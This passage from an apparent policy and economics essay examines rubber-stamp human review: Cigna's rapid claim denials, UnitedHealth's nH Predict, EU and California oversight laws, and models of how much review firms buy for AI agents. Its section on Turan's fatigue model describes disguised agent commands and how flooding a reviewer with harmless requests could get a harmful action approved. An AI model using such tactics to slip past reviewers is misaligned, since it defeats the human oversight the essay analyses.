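The average comes from internal Cigna documents, and ProPublica doesn't show the calculation, but case counts allow a rough check. Cigna sends its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they have handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all refusals. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim.

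Timing can expose *nominal review*, in which a person formally makes the decision but has no time to judge the case:

largest share of cases properly reviewed = average time per case / shortest time a proper review takes

If opening and reading a patient's file takes at least two minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim means that doctors properly reviewed at most 1% of the claims. If the average were 10 seconds, the limit would be about 8%, so the conclusion that most claims got no individual review doesn't depend on the exact average.

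A firm that uses AI agents could apply the same test to its own reviewers at almost no cost, since approval software can record when a request appears and when someone answers it. The test can catch reviews that were too short, but it can't show that a long one was careful, since the reviewer may have been away from the desk. Even a short review may be enough when the evidence is already on the screen, as it often is for Waymo's remote assistants. Cigna's medical directors, by contrast, saw no patient records, according to former employees. A rule like California's, which reserves such decisions for physicians and other licensed clinicians, is hard to enforce if regulators see only the signature.

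### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is ordinary software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. It also said most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, because clinics in its network should not bill them. In a longer reply, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and that a clinic can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected diagnosis code.

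These points limit the harm that PxDx can do, but they don't explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the directors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give more detail. Muney, who had no obvious reason to make his own system look bad, said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviews these claims.

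A quick refusal can still be right. If the list is medically sound and the clinic entered the right code, a doctor who read the whole file would often also refuse. The harm comes when the list doesn't fit the patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had taken because of bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The case is one example of how PxDx can go wrong and doesn't establish how often that happens.

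### UnitedHealth's prediction of how long patients need care

UnitedHealthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, is one of the three largest providers of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Many older patients leave hospital for a *skilled nursing facility*, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. UnitedHealthcare's sister company naviHealth manages this care for it and other insurers. naviHealth's nH Predict software uses data on similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need to stay.

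The estimate for one patient, whose insurer was another naviHealth customer, was 16.6 days. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, found that a naviHealth medical director cited it in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Two days later she was refused further payment. Her lawyer said this was her 17th day in the facility, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

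STAT also reported that managers pressed naviHealth employees to keep stays close to the prediction. According to STAT's summary of the series on the Online Journalism Awards page for *Denied by AI*, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who did not comply risked dismissal. For a 16.6-day prediction, 1% is about four hours. An overall target would allow some long stays if short ones offset them, but it would still make employees reluctant to approve extra days.

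UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* said that the predictions "are estimates only" and help plan a patient's discharge. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who make the decision.

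The company's account and STAT's could both be true. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it without asking a doctor, so pressure on coordinators could shorten stays even if the software never formally denies anything. Unlike in the Cigna case, there are no published figures for how long naviHealth's doctors spend on each denial.

### Denial rates in the Senate report

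The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. They examined *prior authorization*, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, but its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose sharply.

| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
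|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The ninefold rise in denials for skilled nursing facilities doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted evidence that denials also rose steeply at rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Humana had used naviHealth for some of this care since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. CVS denied 19.7% of such requests in 2022, a higher share than UnitedHealthcare.

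The Senate's figures also cover requests for admission, but the main complaint about nH Predict is that it cuts stays short. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from 2022 describes a coordinator using nH Predict to find the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the software decided admissions.

The Senate report treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth said in a court filing that naviHealth began providing some of these services in July 2019. If the filing is right, naviHealth was already involved for part of 2019, so the rise in denials between 2019 and 2022 is not a clean before-and-after comparison.

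The report has better evidence that software made reviews faster. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that a tool for pointing reviewers to relevant evidence had saved six to ten minutes per request in tests. Another model, which separated requests the company could approve automatically from those that needed review, led to faster handling and more denials. According to the committee's minutes, denials rose because the original reviews had missed evidence against approval. That would be an improvement if true, but the report includes no independent check of those cases.

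### Why insurers gain from a quick denial

CVS's internal estimates show that an insurer can save far more on payouts than on reviewers. In October 2022 the company calculated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It estimated the savings from denying 225,000 such admissions at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. Some of those denials were surely justified, but an insurer saves the money whether or not a denial is justified.

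The cost of review therefore has little effect on whether denying an expensive hospital stay saves money, but it determined whether denying Cigna's small claims did. In both cases, the insurer pays for a wrong approval, while the patient bears most of the cost of a wrong denial, which economists call an external cost. Cigna says the savings from PxDx go to its clients, such as employers, and that it doesn't profit from denials, but Muney thought PxDx had certainly increased the company's profits. Even if Cigna is right, patients don't choose how carefully the doctor reviews their claims.

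Few patients appeal, so appeals do little to make wrong denials expensive for insurers. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials, so it would keep 95% of the savings even if every appeal succeeded. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2022.

UnitedHealthcare employees met in December 2022 to discuss using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. This could help patients if it improved decisions in all cases. But if reviewers take extra care only with likely appeals, the company's record on appeal will improve while patients who never appeal get the same quick review as before.

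### The claimed 90% error rate

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is based on how often appeals succeeded, so it has the same selection problem as the reversal rates for content moderation.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and 90 appeals succeed. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least 90 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The 900 denials that weren't appealed could all have been right or all have been wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. A successful appeal may also depend on records that the first reviewer didn't have. A wrong denial doesn't prove that nH Predict's estimate was wrong, or that the doctor relied on it.

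A sample of denials is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who appeals. The health department's inspector general examined a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% should have been approved, which is far below 90%. Insurers denied about 3.4 million requests in 2022. If the same share were wrong, that would be about 440,000 mistakes. There were fewer than 340,000 appeals, so at least 100,000 wrong denials would have gone unappealed.

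The inspector general's figure covers many insurers and doesn't measure the accuracy of PxDx or nH Predict. Cigna could measure its own error rate with a small audit. Reviewing 860 denials, enough to estimate an error rate near 10%, would take about 143 hours at 10 minutes per file. That is more time than its doctors apparently spent on all 300,000 denials.

### The lawsuits

Patients also sued Cigna after ProPublica's article. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the Kisting-Leung case and called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* reports that it also sought to dismiss a later complaint. A motion to dismiss tests whether a complaint makes a valid legal claim, so these filings don't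 settle how carefully Cigna's doctors reviewed insurance claims.

The UnitedHealth case has gone further in court. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* dates the ruling to February 2025. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, but used software instead. In March 2026 the court left open whether the software, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions.

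The case is still far from a verdict. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence concerning the premiums members paid.

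The most useful evidence may come from documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over in March. They include the work of its internal AI review board and records on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. Those records could show whether naviHealth punished employees who approved longer stays than the software predicted.

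## Laws that require a human reviewer

State laws that apply to Cigna and UnitedHealth often require a doctor to review medical denials. Lawmakers have since written similar requirements for other decisions that software makes about people, including hiring in the European Union and firing in California. These laws can stop a firm from removing the reviewer, but they do much less to stop it from cutting the time the reviewer spends on each case.

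### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Article 14 covers the provider's part. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

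- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

A recruiter at the supermarket chain must therefore be able to interview someone the software ranked last. Article 14 doesn't specify how often recruiters must do this, or what share of the software's mistakes they must catch. The wording on automation bias is especially weak, because knowing about a bias may not reduce it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security incidents were no more careful than the rest.

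Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a stadium's cameras matching a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. The stadium cannot act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently rejects 80% of false matches, 4% get past both, compared with 20% for one reviewer. If each rejects only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about 75% still get past both. If EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of these systems.

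Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's duties. The version that applied before this summer's amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which presumably includes deciding how many reviewers to hire. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that firms point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that is enough.

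### Which agents the Act covers

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*. These are either systems used for sensitive purposes, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

The duties for sensitive purposes were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If the number of agent actions doubles every year, the 16-month delay for sensitive purposes means there will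 be about two and a half times as many actions when those duties begin as there would have been on the original date.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on the job it does. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan would normally be high-risk, while one that edits code or refunds customers normally would not. Most of the agent actions in Claude Code and inside Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even when a single command could do a lot of damage.

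The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that a company can't avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. A company also can't easily avoid it by splitting the work among several agents. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the draft excludes only separable components that do strictly procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

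Providers can avoid the oversight requirement by declaring themselves that a system isn't high-risk, if it meets one of four conditions. One condition is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into set categories. A provider that wants to spare its customers the cost of oversight has a reason to interpret the conditions broadly.

### The price of oversight per system

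Before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Commission had researchers estimate what it would cost to comply. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put human oversight at €7,764 per AI system per year. This consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for 27 hours of administrative work on hiring, software upgrades and training. That looks affordable for the reference system, which was worth €170,000, because oversight would cost about 4.6% of its value a year.

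The estimate doesn't depend on how many decisions the system makes. At the study's wage of €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year. The table compares that amount with the cost of reviewing each decision for five minutes.

| Decisions per year | Time per decision within the 200 hours | Cost of five minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | €2,700 |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds | €27,000 |
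| 100,000 | 7.2 seconds | €267,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.72 seconds | €2,670,000 |

A small firm that receives 1,000 job applications a year could have someone read each one carefully within the study's budget. A supermarket chain that uses the same software on 100,000 applications would need more than 40 times that budget for staff to do the same. On the study's budget, its reviewers could spend five minutes each on 2,400 applications, or 2.4% of the total. With a million applications, the same budget would give them less time for each than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged.

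The study gives one price for four kinds of human oversight, which it takes from an earlier Commission paper. A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, review it afterwards, watch the system and stop it if necessary, or set limits on it in advance. The price makes more sense for watching a system than for approving each decision, because one person with a stop button can watch a system whether it makes 1,000 decisions or a million, though probably not equally well. If a person must approve each rejection of an application for social security benefits, one of the study's examples, the work grows with the number of rejections.

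The researchers acknowledged that the estimate needed many assumptions and that nobody yet knew which kind of oversight would count as meaningful in each case. The larger problem is that, to project the cost of compliance to the whole EU, they estimated the number of systems by dividing the value of the AI market by €170,000. Their higher forecast for 2025 gives about 390,000 systems, which would require 39,000 full-time overseers at a tenth of a person per system. If AI becomes cheaper and firms use it for ten times as many decisions while spending the same amount, the estimate would still be 39,000.

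### Medical denials in California

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues may make those decisions. The law covers reviews before and after treatment and applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer couldn't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its system is ordinary software.

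SB 1120 is more demanding than Article 14 in one respect, because it specifies what the reviewer has to consider. The professional must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who sees only two billing codes has not met this requirement. The requirement implies a minimum review time, since reading a medical history takes longer than a second, but the law doesn't state one.

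The law sets only maximum time limits. Insurers generally have five business days to decide on planned care and 72 hours in urgent cases. Regulators can fine an insurer each time it misses a deadline or fails to meet any other requirement, but a late decision is much easier to prove than a careless one. An insurer with too few doctors and a growing queue therefore has a good legal reason to speed up its reviews.

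SB 1120 requires a clinician for denials but lets software approve care alone. This is a sensible division of work because it keeps approvals cheap, while each denial requires paying for a professional's time. If well enforced, the law would restore the incentive Cigna had before PxDx to pay small claims instead of reviewing them.

### Firing decisions in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on automated management in 2025 and signed a narrower one, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The law applies from 1 July 2027. The legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces the final text in *SB 947* (2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, and they can't use the system's output if the human finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

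California's SB 947 allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the same data that the software used. The bill was stricter as it stood in June, when it required the reviewer to carry out an independent investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026).

That change could matter a lot. The committee cites a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose an employer fires a driver because such a system recorded ten dangerous incidents. A reviewer who checks the log will find all ten and can corroborate the decision in five minutes. A reviewer who watches the videos or talks to the driver may find that other people caused most of the incidents, but might need two hours.

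At $100 an hour, the five-minute check costs about $8 and the two-hour investigation $200. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and in court the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Considering the civil penalty alone, a firm would save money by skipping the two-hour investigation if it expected to be caught less than 40% of the time. For the five-minute check, the threshold is below 2%. SB 947 will therefore probably get employers to comply, but with a much weaker form of review than the June bill required.

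Employers may also argue that the rule doesn't apply to them. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so a firm could claim that a manager made the decision and only consulted the software. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

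### Time, workload and catch rate

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or a required catch rate.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | SB 1120 | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Competent and trained, with authority and support | Licensed clinician | Any human |
| What the reviewer must consider | Not specified | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | Data behind the output, or other relevant information |
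| Number of reviewers | Two for remote biometric identification, otherwise not specified | One | One |
| Minimum time per case | None | None | None |
| Maximum workload | None | None | None |
| Required catch rate | None | None | None |

Courts and regulators could still read limits on a reviewer's workload into the general wording of these laws. A recruiter with 5,000 applications to check in a day can't oversee the software "effectively", and arguably doesn't have the "necessary support". But someone would have to bring that case, and a firm can't know in advance where the limit is.

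A fixed minimum time would be easy to enforce, but reviewers could leave the case open for two minutes while they did something else, and some cases take only five seconds to review. A limit on workload is somewhat harder to evade, but it doesn't prevent the approval fatigue seen with permission prompts. A required catch rate would come closest to what lawmakers want, provided someone measures it.

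### Whether a weak requirement is worse than none

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found two main faults. First, the policies depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research shows that people often follow bad advice and sometimes overrule good advice. Second, the promise of a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the caseworker who makes the final decision, and can blame the caseworker when something goes wrong.

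How much this second fault matters depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose a welfare office decides 100,000 cases a year, and its staff get 3% of them wrong. New software would get 5% wrong, and caseworkers checking it would catch 13.6% of its errors, leaving 4,320 wrong decisions a year. If the office would have bought the software anyway, the review prevents 680 wrong decisions a year. If it could buy the software only because it promised human review, the promise leads to 1,320 more wrong decisions a year than the staff made before.

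Green's argument therefore seems strongest for public bodies, which need political support for a controversial system. It is weaker for firms that already let agents act without review and would continue to do so. Part of the objection also doesn't apply in the EU, where human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, so a provider can't use a nominal reviewer to escape the Act's other requirements.

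Requiring a reviewer also creates a record and makes someone answerable, even if the reviewer catches few errors. ProPublica's figures on Cigna were damaging largely because a doctor was supposed to have reviewed each claim. If no law or contract had required a human, deciding a claim in a second would have been seen as a sign of efficient software. The contract claims against UnitedHealth likewise depend on an alleged promise that humans would make the decisions.

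SB 1120 makes this accountability quite direct by requiring an insurer that refuses care to give the patient's physician, in its written notice, the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A clinician who signed 60,000 denials a month and received a ten-minute call about one in every 100 would spend 100 hours a month on the phone. SB 947 requires less. The employee learns that a human corroborated the decision and gets contact details for someone to ask, who need not be the reviewer.

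Green's worry about blame applies if the reviewer is punished for a workload that managers chose. The California laws mostly avoid this by penalizing the insurer or the employer. They also depend on the injured person knowing about the decision and being able to complain. Patients and fired employees receive a notice, but customers whose data an agent has exposed through a careless command receive one only if the firm discovers the exposure.

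### Testing the reviewers

Green proposes that before public agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that their planned oversight works and then submit the plan to public review. This would be much better than requiring a reviewer's signature, and it could apply to firms too.

Deciding what counts as evidence of compliance is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options for the AI Act that range from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the recruiter received training and has a button to overrule the software. An experiment would give recruiters applications that the software had ranked wrongly and count how many mistakes they corrected. According to the paper, such experiments take a lot of resources, which may tempt regulators to settle for the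 checklist.

Reviewers' time is a small part of the cost of testing how many errors they catch. Measuring a catch rate near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted errors. At five minutes each and €32 an hour, reviewing them costs about €670, less than a tenth of the Commission study's annual figure for oversight. As with other audit samples, this cost doesn't depend on the number of decisions. Preparing realistic errors would cost more, and an auditor would have to mix them with ordinary cases so that reviewers didn't recognise the test.

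SB 1120 already requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically and revise it to improve accuracy, but it doesn't require similar reviews of the clinicians who check the software. In Europe, the guidance on Article 14 would be a natural place to include a test of reviewers' performance, because regulators can revise guidance without new legislation. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human Oversight Guideline* that explains the article to firms paragraph by paragraph.

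Firms have little reason to voluntarily test what share of errors their reviewers catch. If a firm finds that its reviewers catch only 14% of errors, it has to pay for better review or keep a document that a plaintiff could use against it. If it never measures the rate, it can still cite its organisational chart as evidence that it has human reviewers.

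## Two models of how much human review firms buy

Where no law sets the amount of review, a firm decides how much to buy. A firm that cares only about money will pay for a review when the loss it expects to avoid is larger than the cost. Two papers from 2026 model different parts of this decision, one about a reviewer who gets tired and the other about firms that find checking too expensive.

### The break-even rule

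A review is worth buying when:

chance of harm × catch rate × loss to the firm > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $0.50, which buys 90 seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour or 18 seconds at $100 an hour. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the review saves the firm money only if a harmful action would cost it more than about $5,600. Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment caught 13.6%, and at that rate the loss would have to exceed about $36,800. Deleting a customer's database could easily cost that much, but refunding the wrong order would not.

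Firms can apply the rule separately to each group of actions, which is the economic case for escalation. In the earlier weighted-sampling example, 80 of the 10,000 actions marked as risky were harmful, compared with 20 of the other 990,000. At a 90% catch rate, a $0.50 review of a risky action pays for itself if the loss from a harmful action exceeds about $69, while for the other actions the threshold is about $27,500.

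This version of the rule overstates the net benefit of review in two ways. It assumes that catching a harmful action prevents the whole loss, which is true when reviewers approve actions beforehand but not when they audit them afterward. It also leaves out the cost of mistaken refusals. If reviewers wrongly refuse one harmless action in 100, and each refusal wastes $5 of work, the average cost of a review rises by about five cents.

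### How poor review leads to less review

A low catch rate makes review worth less, so the firm has a reason to spend less on it, which lowers the catch rate further. Suppose a harmful action costs the firm $20,000 and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The expected loss without review is then $2 per action. The costs and catch rates in this table are assumptions, except for the 13.6%.

| Review | Cost | Catch rate | Expected loss avoided | Gain to the firm |
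|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Glance | $0.05 | 2% | $0.04 | −$0.01 |
| Hurried | $0.50 | 13.6% | $0.27 | −$0.23 |
| Careful | $1.00 | 90% | $1.80 | +$0.80 |

A firm that starts with hurried review can save 45 cents by cutting it to a glance, and loses 23 cents of protection. It then gains another cent by dropping review. Each cut makes sense on its own, but the firm would have been 80 cents better off with careful review. It would have had to double its spending on review that was already losing money to find this out.

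A firm can therefore escape the loop, but only if better review is available at a reasonable price and someone measures the catch rate. Without that measurement, managers can't tell which row of the table describes their firm.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Emre Turan, models a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and gets worse after that:

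reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. For the first C reviews, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews, 60% reliable at the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th.

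Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Some were disguised attacks, such as an encoded deletion command. Others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous.

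The paper's guard program scored clear cases with fixed rules and the rest with a language model. Turan varied the threshold for sending actions to the reviewer and calculated how many dangerous actions would get through because either the guard program or the tired reviewer allowed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
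|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer was safer than sending all of them, but this result depends entirely on the fatigue formula. When Turan left fatigue out and weighed missed dangers against false alarms, the best policy was to send almost everything, because the guard program was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones.

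The formula also implies a cost that the break-even rule omits. In a long queue, one unnecessary request near the start pushes every later request back by one place. Forty of those requests each lose two percentage points of reliability, for a total loss equal to 80% of one fresh review. With the $20,000 loss and one harmful action in 10,000, this comes to $1.60, more than three times the $0.50 the firm pays for the reviewer's time. Anyone trying to get a harmful action approved could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests.

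Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. He presents the result as a consequence of a plausible model and calls for a study that fits the curve to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is consistent with the direction of the curve. But they caught only about 17% even at the start, whereas the reviewer in Turan's model starts by catching everything, so the true losses could be much higher than the table shows.

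The labels are also one author's judgments. As a check, Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

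A firm shouldn't take 64% as a target, because two-thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous by Turan's definition. An agent might instead take 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. If the reviewer sees all 1,000 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the formula predicts that the reviewer catches two or three of the 10. If the reviewer sees only the 25 actions that the guard program rates riskiest, and eight of those are dangerous, the reviewer catches all eight. The best share to review in this example is close to 2.5%.

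The result also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would do no harm, because even a tired reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions among them and the guard program would have caught none. So the model fits approval, where an agent waits for each answer, better than audits, where the firm can choose the order.

Finally, the model has only one reviewer. Five people with a capacity of 25 actions each could review all 125 without getting tired. Turan's paper doesn't address the economic question of whether a firm would hire the other four.

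### Cost to automate and cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do address it. Where Turan fixes the number of reviewers and lets their quality vary, these three economists treat the quality of verification as given and ask which tasks a firm can afford to verify. They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

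cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

A mistake that stops a program from compiling shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to show. Catalini and colleagues include this delay in the cost of review because whoever approves the work remains answerable until the outcome is known. The labour formula leaves the delay out. Including it probably overstates the cost when nobody holds the reviewer answerable, as with a developer clicking through permission prompts.

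A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than a human's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verifying it costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

More computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying it. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks worth automating, until that share reaches 100%. Suppose that agents can cheaply do 40 of a firm's 100 tasks and that people can affordably verify 30 of those. After computing power doubles, agents can cheaply do 80 tasks, and people can affordably verify perhaps 45 of them. The number of tasks that agents can do but people can't affordably verify has then risen from 10 to 35.

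The cost to verify may even rise. In the model, people gain experience from routine work or simulated practice and lose it at a constant rate. If agents do half of the routine work and nobody replaces the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Hiring more experienced experts doesn't necessarily lower the cost. An expert with four times the experience verifies four times as fast, but if that expert earns eight times as much, each verification costs twice as much.

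Catalini and colleagues derive their results from assumed relationships rather than estimating them from data. They only sketch how firms choose a verification budget, and plan to develop that part later. Their model also barely covers partial review, though in practice a firm that can't afford to verify a whole task can still check a sample of the results.

### Why unverified deployment can pay

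In the model, the harm from unverified work grows with the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody verifies, and how far their behaviour departs from what people intended. The firm pays for only part of this harm. It spends on verification until another dollar would reduce its own losses by less than a dollar. If it bears none of the harm, its verification budget falls to the minimum. The budget rises with its share of the harm and with the number of agents, and falls as agents become better behaved.

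In the break-even rule, the firm's loss is the total harm multiplied by the share the firm pays. The table shows the expected loss that a review saves the firm when one action in 10,000 is harmful and each harmful action does $20,000 of damage in total.

| Share of the harm the firm pays | Saved per review at a 90% catch rate | Saved per review at 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.18 | $0.03 |
| 50% | $0.90 | $0.14 |
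| 100% | $1.80 | $0.27 |

At a 90% catch rate, a $0.50 review pays for itself only if the firm bears at least 28% of the harm. Below that share, the firm makes more money by skipping the review, even though each review would prevent $1.80 of expected harm. At a 13.6% catch rate, the review loses money even for a firm that bears all of the harm. Making firms liable therefore does little to increase review when the catch rate is low.

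Cheaper computing also leads firms to take actions they would not have taken before. Suppose an action is worth 10 cents to a firm and has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $5,000 of damage, of which the firm would pay $500. The firm's expected loss from damage is five cents. If the computing costs 10 cents, the action loses money. If the computing costs two cents, the firm can expect to earn three cents as long as nobody reviews the action, while outsiders bear an expected loss of 45 cents. A 50-cent review would cost five times what the action is worth. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would drop the action instead of reviewing it.

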